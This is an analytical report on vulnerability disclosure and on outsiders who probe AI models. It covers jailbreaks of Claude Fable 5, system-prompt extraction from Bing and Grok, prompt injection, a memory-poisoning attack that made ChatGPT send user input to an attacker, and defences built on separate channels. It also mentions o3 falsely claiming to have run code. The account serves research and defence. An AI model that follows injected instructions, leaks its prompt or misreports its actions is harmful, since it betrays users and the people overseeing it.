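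Shi, Zou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Rescorla's strongest claim, that there might be no depletion of vulnerabilities at all, now looks wrong for software that people examine closely and repair.

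A falling number of reports can also mean that nobody is looking. OpenSSL, the software that encrypted much of the web's traffic, had a tiny budget and few reported vulnerabilities until April 2014, when researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. By the end of 2016 the project was making three times as many changes a month as before and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). Its code had also become simpler, although someone judging by the vulnerability count alone would have thought OpenSSL was getting worse.

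Heartbleed led to an overhaul of OpenSSL, much as the Morris worm had led to better emergency coordination. The overhaul removed many other flaws, a benefit that Rescorla's inequality omits because he weighed flaws one at a time. However, professionals at Google and a Finnish security company found Heartbleed, so it is better evidence for the value of outside scrutiny than for the value of amateurs.

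### Faster patches and cheap labour

Rescorla also left out the pressure that publicity puts on vendors, because he knew of no good data showing that embarrassment worked. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) supplied some in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after public disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

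For example, suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw is secret, so the average wait is 100 days. If publication raises the chance to 2.5% a day, the average wait falls to 40 days. This supports the old complaint on Bugtraq that vendors acted only when they had to.

The finding does not show whether customers were better off, because attackers also know about the flaw during those 40 days. The published flaws were not a random sample, so they may have differed from unpublished ones in ways that also affected how fast vendors worked. A patch also protects customers only once they install it, as Code Red had shown. The finding fits coordinated disclosure best, since a deadline can hurry the vendor before attackers learn about the flaw.

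Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), of the University of California, Berkeley, asked the narrower question of whether bounties are a cheap way to find flaws. Over three years, Google's programme for Chrome cost about $580,000 for 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, while Mozilla's programme for Firefox cost about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $3,000 each. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

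Network Computing reports that the bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team would have cost about $500 a day. Each company got roughly a quarter of its fixes from outsiders for about the price of one employee.

Bounties are cheap partly because hunters who find nothing work for free. The daily cost also leaves out the pay of the staff who read the reports, which mattered less in 2013 than it does now. Browsers used by hundreds of millions of people also attract skilled hunters more readily than the software in a hospital pump does.

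The comparison also treats all flaws as equally worth finding. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), another study of the Chrome and Firefox programmes, points out that a report's value depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts could find and fix it. A bounty may add almost no safety if only one very patient person would ever notice the flaw, or if the company's staff would have fixed it the following week. The valuable reports concern flaws that attackers would soon find and the company's staff would not, but the people running a bounty programme can't easily tell which flaws those are.

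### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two studies published in 2017 gave seemingly conflicting estimates of how often different people find the same vulnerability. For one of them, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers can use before the vendor learns of them. In a typical year, outsiders found and publicised about 5.7% of those that were still secret, and within 90 days the figure was below 1%.

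*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a rediscovery rate more than twice as high, using reports sent to software makers. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before the public learned of it, and included only fairly serious flaws.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
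| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL's code for years before two groups found it within days of each other. This famous rediscovery is not among the duplicates because OpenSSL credited only one of the groups in its records.

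These estimates depend on how researchers count. The first version of the paper, in July 2017, gave 15 to 20% a year, as The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported. Critics then noticed that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged the mistake within weeks and put Chrome at 6 to 9%. After checking the records by hand, they settled on 10.8% in October. They also withdrew a claim about how many of the National Security Agency's secret flaws other people would find, because outsiders don't know what kinds of flaw the agency keeps.

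The two groups were studying different kinds of flaw. RAND's collection consisted of flaws that skilled people had chosen to turn into working attacks and managed to keep secret. Bounty hunters often run similar tools on the same popular programs, so they tend to find the same easy flaws. Figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues fit this explanation. Hunters rediscovered 16.9% of the most serious flaws but 28.1% of those one level down.

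Neither group measured how often attackers find a flaw that an honest researcher already knows about, which is the rate Rescorla needed. Herr and colleagues counted only people who reported their finds, and they stopped counting once a patch was out. RAND could see a second discovery only when it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry more about foreign spies finding the same flaw and keeping it secret too. *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) acknowledges that comparing several private collections would have been better, and that the results apply only to similar collections.

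The length of time matters at least as much as the choice of data. If 5.76% of secret flaws became public every year, any one flaw would have about a 45% chance of becoming public within ten years. Under Rescorla's inequality, a p of 5.76% justifies publication only if secret exploitation would do about 16 times as much harm as public exploitation, while a p of 45% requires only about 1.2 times as much. Rediscovery by honest researchers accounts for some of that 45%, so the true threshold is higher than 1.2. The yearly rate isn't really constant either. According to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, a quarter of RAND's flaws did not last 18 months, which is hard to reconcile with a rate below 6% a year. Herr and Ablon (2017) warned in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the percentage depends heavily on the interval.

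RAND found that rediscovery in any one year was uncommon, as Rescorla expected. But the flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, whereas he had assumed that secret exploitation would come to light within about a month. A spy agency or criminal group that uses a flaw sparingly against valuable targets could do a great deal of damage in that time. So for the hardest flaws, p may be low while S is very high. Nobody has good data on S, because it consists of attacks that the victims have not noticed.

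On balance, the evidence favours reporting flaws privately to a vendor that can fix them and deliver the fix quickly. It gives much less support to publishing flaws that the owner can't or won't repair. Most of the evidence comes from a few well-examined programs, and all of it dates from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person days or weeks.

### When repair is the bottleneck

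Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share still means more exploited flaws when the total rises. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 that attackers have used, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. If AI were mostly adding trivial flaws to the list, the share should have fallen, although attackers may also be using AI to exploit flaws they would once have ignored. The count for 2026 will grow as investigators discover more attacks. Still, about 98.6% of recorded flaws have led to no known attack, so it matters a great deal which ones get fixed first.

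Fixes have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck later checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. The true share could therefore be a good deal higher, but it would have to be many times higher for fixes to have kept up.

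AI changes both sides of Rescorla's inequality. It probably raises p, because if a widely available model finds a flaw for one person, it is likely to find it for others too. OpenAI reported that its Codex Security tool had independently identified four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a common piece of networking software, later fixed. This is a single case that the company chose to publicise, but four out of six is far above any rediscovery rate from 2017. Simon's objection that different people find the same bugs is much stronger when they use the same tools. Keeping quiet about a flaw is therefore riskier than it was in 2004.

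But P also rises if the details of flaws become public before maintainers can fix them. A 90-day deadline can help push a large company to make a repair it has been putting off. It helps much less when the maintainers are two volunteers who already have 300 reports to read, and if they miss the deadline, attackers get the details while every customer is still exposed.

Many of those reports are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its bounty programme, which began in 2019, had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then people hoping for a reward began sending his small team convincing AI-written descriptions of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg first required reporters to say whether they had used AI and banned those who sent rubbish, then closed the bounty at the end of January 2026. In *The end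 of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he wrote that more than 15% of reports used to be real, but that from 2025 the figure was below 5%.

Stenberg blamed the reward as well as the technology. A bounty pays for correct reports and does not penalize false ones. That worked tolerably when a plausible report took hours of skilled work to write. Curl still accepted unpaid reports, and Stenberg did not object to competent people using AI. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers had used AI tools to search curl's code, checked their findings and sent in a long list that led to dozens of fixes.

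When a program already has a long queue of unfixed flaws, an amateur who reports one more ordinary flaw may now add nothing, or make things slightly worse by taking up a maintainer's time. Suppose a project has 1,000 reported flaws and can fix 200 of them this year. If attackers will use 1.4% of the 1,000, 14 matter most. Fixing 200 at random would remove about three of those 14, while a perfect ranking would let the project remove them all. An amateur could prevent several attacks, however, by showing which flaws an attacker could really use or by sending a tested patch with the report.

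Outsiders can also look for flaws where nobody is running an expensive model, such as in abandoned software or cheap devices whose makers have lost interest. Those flaws are often the hardest to fix, though, and finding one may only give owners a reason to stop using the product. Where a vendor has the staff to fix a flaw but prefers to deny it, outsiders are as useful as they were in the days of Bugtraq.

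Rescorla's exception for new kinds of flaw has become more important as ordinary flaws have become easier to find. Keeping the dangerous function `gets` out of the C standard, which included it until 2011, would probably have prevented more break-ins than a person reporting buffer overflows one at a time over those years.

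## Who probes AI models from outside, and what has their work changed?

AI models have many new kinds of flaw for outsiders to find, and almost anyone can look for them by typing ordinary sentences into a chatbot. Phone phreaks, by contrast, needed perfect pitch, an organ or some skill with a soldering iron.

### Twenty-eight early probers

Inie and colleagues held 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, recording 1,603 minutes in total, or nearly an hour per interview. They started with the people who posted most about jailbreaking on Twitter, Slack and Discord, and asked each of them to suggest others. They stopped when new interviews no longer added much to their categories.

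The activity had no agreed name yet. Six interviewees called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, a military term for playing the enemy in an exercise. Others preferred scrying, alchemy or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues settled on red teaming and defined it by five characteristics. It was limit-seeking, meaning that people tried to make a model do what its makers did not want. It was also non-malicious, manual and collaborative, and it required the mindset of an alchemist, who mixes things without knowing why they react.

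Most interviewees probed models in their own time, and an attempt usually took 15 minutes to an afternoon. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another worried about where the technology was going and wanted people to stop believing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had it under control.

The finding that the interviewees meant no harm is the weakest of the five. It relies on their own accounts, and it is partly true by definition because Inie and colleagues counted only openly shared, well-meant attacks as red teaming. One interviewee also helped analyse the interviews. The sample was mostly male, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to talk. The study is good evidence of what a small, visible group did and how its members explained it, but it can't show how common their motives were.

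The phreaks would have recognised most of those motives. One interviewee described perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who built on one another's ideas as if in improvised theatre, much as phreaks had done on the Vancouver conference call. Another wanted what John Draper had wanted from the telephone company: "I want somebody to hire me to do this." But people who simply wanted something for nothing had less reason to join in than they'd had with phreaking, because an early jailbreak mostly produced something funny or shocking to post online, whereas a blue box saved its owner money. The interviewees were also more careful about credit than the phreaks' admirers had been. One insisted that most of the examples in his widely read post were other people's work.

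### A quarter of chatbot users

By 2024, many ordinary users had tried to get around a chatbot's refusal. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. Just over a third of the adults screened were weekly users, so this works out at roughly one British adult in eleven.

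Among them, 129 said they wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted a particular piece of information. Men were 57% of the weekly users but nearly three-quarters of those who had tried to get past a refusal.

The survey question was broad enough to include people who had only rephrased a request. One respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking". Few of these people would have thought of reporting what they found, and they had more in common with someone who got a dime back from a pay phone than with a phone phreak like Joe Engressia.

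Some people now jailbreak AI models for profit. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim, who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Phreaking also had sellers, such as Al Gilbertson.

Outsiders do four kinds of work on AI models: they test safeguards, reveal hidden instructions, document odd or harmful behaviour, and find security holes in products built on models. For each kind, the three tests of influence are whether the company already knew what they found, whether a change followed, and whether that change would have happened anyway.

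### Testing safeguards

During the two months of interviews, participants saw developers block their jailbreaks from one week to the next. Inie and colleagues think this happened partly because the community worked so openly, which is plausible, since developers were reading the same posts. Company testers also borrowed from the hobbyists. One professional said their team had begun with an academic framework, then started over and did what Twitter users were doing.

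These fixes mostly removed particular jailbreaks and left the underlying weakness. As far as another professional could recall, the team had made every model it tested misbehave.

The best-known hobbyist is an anonymous jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny said that AI companies had been in touch and were "quite impressed", and that contract work, including some red teaming, paid the bills. In May 2024 Pliny released a customised version of ChatGPT that answered questions the normal version refused, and OpenAI soon removed it. A year later Pliny appeared in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025*, gaining respectability much sooner than Draper did.

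Pliny's most disputed claim concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The model is unusually good at hacking, so Anthropic added classifiers, separate systems that check for dangerous content. In sensitive areas such as hacking and biological weapons, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after the release, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to get past these restrictions. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and what were allegedly Fable 5's hidden instructions.

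Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models and does not switch off the classifiers. According to the company, some of the answers did not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

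Part of this dispute is over what "jailbreak" means. In the usual broad sense, talking a model out of a refusal counts as one, and Anthropic concedes that this can be done. But the company's distinction matters for safety, because a chatbot that repeats information about explosives found in any library embarrasses its maker but doesn't help a bomber. Anthropic has the better argument on that point, though outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Only the company can search its usage records, and it had a commercial interest in finding nothing. Pliny also has a stake in the dispute, with a reputation that depends on beating new models quickly.

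The claim is also weak on the first test of influence. Anthropic already knew that people could talk models out of refusals, and its strongest protections did not depend on those refusals.

Other people were testing Fable 5 too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states that the restriction on cyberattacks was "bypassed within days". Another reported bypass, which Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026), led to a US government order against the model. Anthropic then invited security researchers to submit possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. Quartz (2026) reports this as part of the company's response to that incident, so the invitation resulted more from the order and the bypass behind it than from Pliny's work.

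### Revealing hidden instructions

Most chatbots work from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company writes and users do not normally see. In February 2023, within days of Microsoft launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine, a Stanford University student named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. The prompt included the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, and an instruction to keep that name secret. Microsoft confirmed that the prompt was genuine. Liu's method stopped working, but he soon found another.

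Microsoft already knew what was in the instructions because it had written them, but Liu showed how easily a user could extract them. The public learned much more than Microsoft did, because people could now see that a chatbot's manner came partly from a page of English that somebody at the company could edit.

Outsiders had a greater effect on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025 users of its chatbot, Grok, noticed an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it, and Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said an employee had added it without asking. If so, xAI's managers learned of the instruction from users.

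That May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, including a baseball player's pay. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Within about two days, the company said it would publish Grok's prompts, have staff review every change to them and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

This is one of the clearest cases of outsiders causing a change, because xAI adopted the new policy almost at once and gave the incident as its reason. Anthropic had started publishing the main instructions for its Claude chatbot in August 2024 without a comparable scandal, so xAI might eventually have done the same anyway, but very probably not that week. The outsiders were mostly ordinary users who had received a strange answer and posted it.

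Publication soon proved useful. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, outsiders could see in the published prompt that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and they could see when the company deleted that line. xAI later blamed other instructions in its software, which shows that a published prompt can be genuine but incomplete.

Companies can also hide limits on what a model will do. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over such limits, and that the company had backed down by the day after the launch. Anthropic already knew about the limits, and it would hardly have dropped them so quickly without the complaints. This is good evidence that outside pressure works, but weaker evidence that probing does, because people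 can object to a hidden limit however they learn of it.

### Documenting odd or harmful behaviour

Bing's chatbot also became hostile or declared its love in some long conversations. Users posted examples, and on 16 February 2023 the New York Times published a two-hour exchange in which the chatbot urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each.

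Microsoft had received at least one warning in November 2022, when someone using a test version complained on its support forum that Sydney was rude and misbehaving. Like the Bundespost in 1984, Microsoft had a private complaint and acted after a public embarrassment. It would surely have addressed the problem eventually, since few people want an argumentative search engine, but the publicity probably explains why it acted that week. The limit was a crude repair that kept users away from the conditions that produced the behaviour, and Microsoft began relaxing it within days.

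A company can also act against the person who found the problem. In December 2023 Reid Southen, a film artist, found that the image generator Midjourney could produce pictures almost identical to frames from well-known movies. He and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, published many examples in IEEE Spectrum the next month. By their account, Midjourney banned Southen and added a warning to its terms of service that users who tried to infringe copyright could face legal action.

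Midjourney already had reason to know about the problem, because academic researchers had shown in early 2023 that image generators sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data. Its first visible changes put the responsibility on users and left the model as it was, similar to how AT&T went after the magazine Ramparts in 1972. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, and their complaint included many pictures of their own characters that it had generated. Southen and Marcus may have drawn attention to the issue, but the studios' lawyers could have quickly made such pictures themselves.

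### Finding security holes in products

A flaw in a model becomes more serious when a company connects the model to a website, an email account or somebody's files. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed publicly that a user's text could override the instructions a developer had given to GPT-3, an OpenAI model. That same week Simon Willison, a programmer, named the problem prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older flaw in which a website visitor's text becomes a database command. Pranksters then hijacked a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and its owner took it offline.

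OpenAI probably already knew about the weakness Goodside demonstrated. A security company called Preamble says it had privately reported it to OpenAI four months earlier. In April 2024, nineteen months after the demonstration, OpenAI described a way of training models to rank a developer's instructions above text from users and outside documents. Even without Goodside's demonstration, OpenAI would have needed something similar to sell models that read people's email.

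The name "prompt injection" may have had more influence than the discovery itself, because programmers who had spent years guarding against database injection could see at once what sort of problem they had. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to know that they should not build some applications until somebody found a fix. He described a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories. He explained prompt injection to the person who had shown him the site, and that person then got it to produce pictures of beheadings.

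Johann Rehberger, a security engineer who blogs about such flaws, has a stronger claim to have caused a fix. In May 2024 he told OpenAI that an attacker could plant false information in ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI closed the report, calling the problem a safety issue rather than a security issue. Rehberger then built a demonstration in which a planted memory made ChatGPT send everything the user typed to an attacker. That September, OpenAI released a partial fix.

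OpenAI knew about the weakness by then only because Rehberger had told it, and it had decided to do nothing. The fix blocked the route his demonstration had used to get data out, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI needed to see a working attack before it acted, much as Bruce Schneier would have predicted. The fix was incomplete, though, because attackers could still use documents and web pages to plant false memories.

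### From hobby to institution

In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, several AI companies provided models for the public to attack in a test at the hacker conference DEF CON. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House science office in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called the test the first public event of its kind.

According to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, 2,244 people sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. That is an average of about 73 messages and eight conversations per person. Participants could choose from 21 challenges, which covered bias and misinformation as well as security. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, whose headline rounds the message count up, reports that 220 of the participants were community college students.

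CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards, and that building an industry to test them would not be easy. Particular repairs are hard to trace to the event, but it showed that a company could let thousands of strangers attack its model without disaster. The Pentagon had taken a similar step with its websites in 2016.

The organisers were not fully independent of the companies. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the final report. The report's authors included employees of Cohere and Google, two of the companies that supplied models. The authors said their analysis was independent, but they had shown the report to corporate partners before publishing it.

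The 2024 contest set a harder task. *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model is supposed to do. If a card says that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, a screenshot of one harmful answer doesn't disprove it. But if the model answers 30 out of 100 such requests, the card is almost certainly wrong. To show this, a prober has to choose a fair sample of requests and count the results, which is closer to laboratory work than to phreaking.

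Other contests pay for successful attacks, which gives people a reason besides curiosity to probe AI models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in spring 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in thirty. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company reopened its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents.

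Developers also run their own bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on an early version of its classifiers, describes one that invited 405 people. Applicants had to say whether they were newcomers, part-timers and hobbyists, or full-time bounty hunters, and most of those invited had jailbroken models before. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody found one.

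In February 2025 Anthropic opened a different version to the public for a week, with eight questions. Four people got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first version also refused many harmless requests, which made it harder to beat. Anthropic had designed the classifiers before inviting outsiders to test them, but the outsiders showed the company where its system failed before it put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 that May.

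Some people now test AI models from outside as a full-time job. Transluce, a non-profit research group, tested a version of OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025 and found that it often claimed to have done things it hadn't, such as running code on a laptop it did not have. Hobbyists had been posting examples of chatbots making things up for years, but Transluce could search large numbers of conversations for a pattern.

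Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be clearly undesirable, useful to attackers and technically fixable. Transluce will normally tell the developer about a vulnerability first and publish within 60 days. For behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation and deception, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer, since there may be no fix to wait for and publicity may help people choose a safer product.

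Transluce's disclosure policy follows AEF-1, a standard that requires independent evaluators to publish such rules. Pliny can post a finding on the day of a launch, but an evaluator who wants deeper access may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Transluce acknowledges that such an agreement could prevent it from following the policy.

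## Can flaws in AI models be rated, reported and fixed like flaws in software?

A 90-day deadline for fixing a flaw makes sense only if someone can fix it in that time. Companies can do this for many security holes in AI products, but some weaknesses that probers find follow from how language models work. The old telephone network had a similar weakness.

### One channel for data and commands

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a May 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier traces a weakness in old telephone networks and one in language models to the same cause. Phreaks could control long-distance lines because the network carried control tones on the same channel as voices, a design called in-band signalling. A language model likewise takes in its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has to read as one sequence of text, so an email assistant may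 obey orders that a stranger has put in an email.

AT&T could change its tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but the flaw remained until control signals moved to a separate channel. Schneier expects defences for language models to be piecemeal in the same way. A developer can block a particular attack after learning about it, but attacks can be worded in endless ways. Giving instructions a separate channel would also make a model much less useful, because the text it reads has to be able to change what it does. For example, someone who attaches a style guide and asks for a letter that follows it wants the model to take instructions from the attachment.

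Many of the defences developers have tried since then fit this prediction. Developers have trained models to give less weight to instructions in outside documents and added filters that check for signs of an attack. These measures make attacks fail more often, but the model or filter still has to distinguish instructions from other text by the words themselves.

Some designs proposed in 2025 instead build a second channel around the model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of a meeting in an email and add it to a calendar. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan to open the email, extract a date and create an event. A second model reads the email but has no access to any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and accepts nothing from the second model except a date. If the email contains an order to send files to a stranger, the order has no effect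 because the plan has no step for sending files, so an attacker can at most supply the wrong date.

This is an exception to Schneier's pessimism, but it has the drawback he predicted. If the user wants the assistant to do whatever the boss's latest email asks, nobody can write the plan before reading the email. The design also doesn't prevent jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. A separate channel for control signals kept phreaks out because telephone customers had no legitimate reason to send those signals, but chatbot users have to give the model instructions.

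In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible hostile prompt (described in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, 2026). An imperfect safeguard can still defeat nearly everyone who tests it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also expects the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests to remain exploitable, but thinks developers can make attacks much harder.

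### Fixes that work most of the time

A programmer can remove a bug by correcting a loop that runs one step too far, but retraining a model or a filter usually only changes how often an attack works. Suppose a filter stops a particular attack 99% of the time, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Someone who tries 100 times then has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not so independent, and companies combine filters with monitoring so that they can close an attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt.

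A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. It may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. One screenshot is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a jailbreak is, and a few failed attempts do not show that the developer has fixed it. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance of seeing only refusals, and would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report about a model therefore needs to include a success rate, whereas one demonstration is often enough for a report to a software company.

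The harm from a jailbreak may also fall on people who have never used the model. The owner of a flawed web server has good reason to install a patch. But if a chatbot helps somebody break into a hospital's network, the hospital suffers and cannot patch the chatbot. The chatbot's honest customers may want weaker filters, because the filters sometimes block their work. This undermines an old argument for full disclosure, that customers need the details to protect themselves. The argument still works fairly well for prompt injection, where the user is usually the victim and can disconnect the assistant from email.

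Developers of hosted models have one advantage over software companies. When they change a model or filter, every user gets the new version at once, whereas the Code Red worm spread through servers whose owners hadn't installed a patch released a month earlier. But developers can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Fable 5 goes offline

In June 2026 a single jailbreak led the US government to force two AI models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

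According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing those safeguards before the release. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

By 11 June, researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. They were professionals, and their company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had early access to its hacking models. It is unclear whether they were testing on their own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

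Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first, as coordinated disclosure requires. The finding then reached the White House partly by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

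The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes and no earlier warning that the government saw a security threat. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten o'clock it had switched both models off for everyone.

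Lutnick apparently expected this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that on a call that evening Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The government had never before used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

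### The government's case

The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security pointed out, so its case has to be pieced together from a leaked letter and officials' remarks. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied on a power over emerging technologies from a 2018 law, which the Commerce Department had never used before. Export control experts doubted that it covered a model that people use remotely, since nobody ships it abroad.

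David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration then issued the order reluctantly. Another official told Axios that competing models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also reports that an official thought the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

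The same official said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, but a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 beforehand. Different agencies may have told the company different things.

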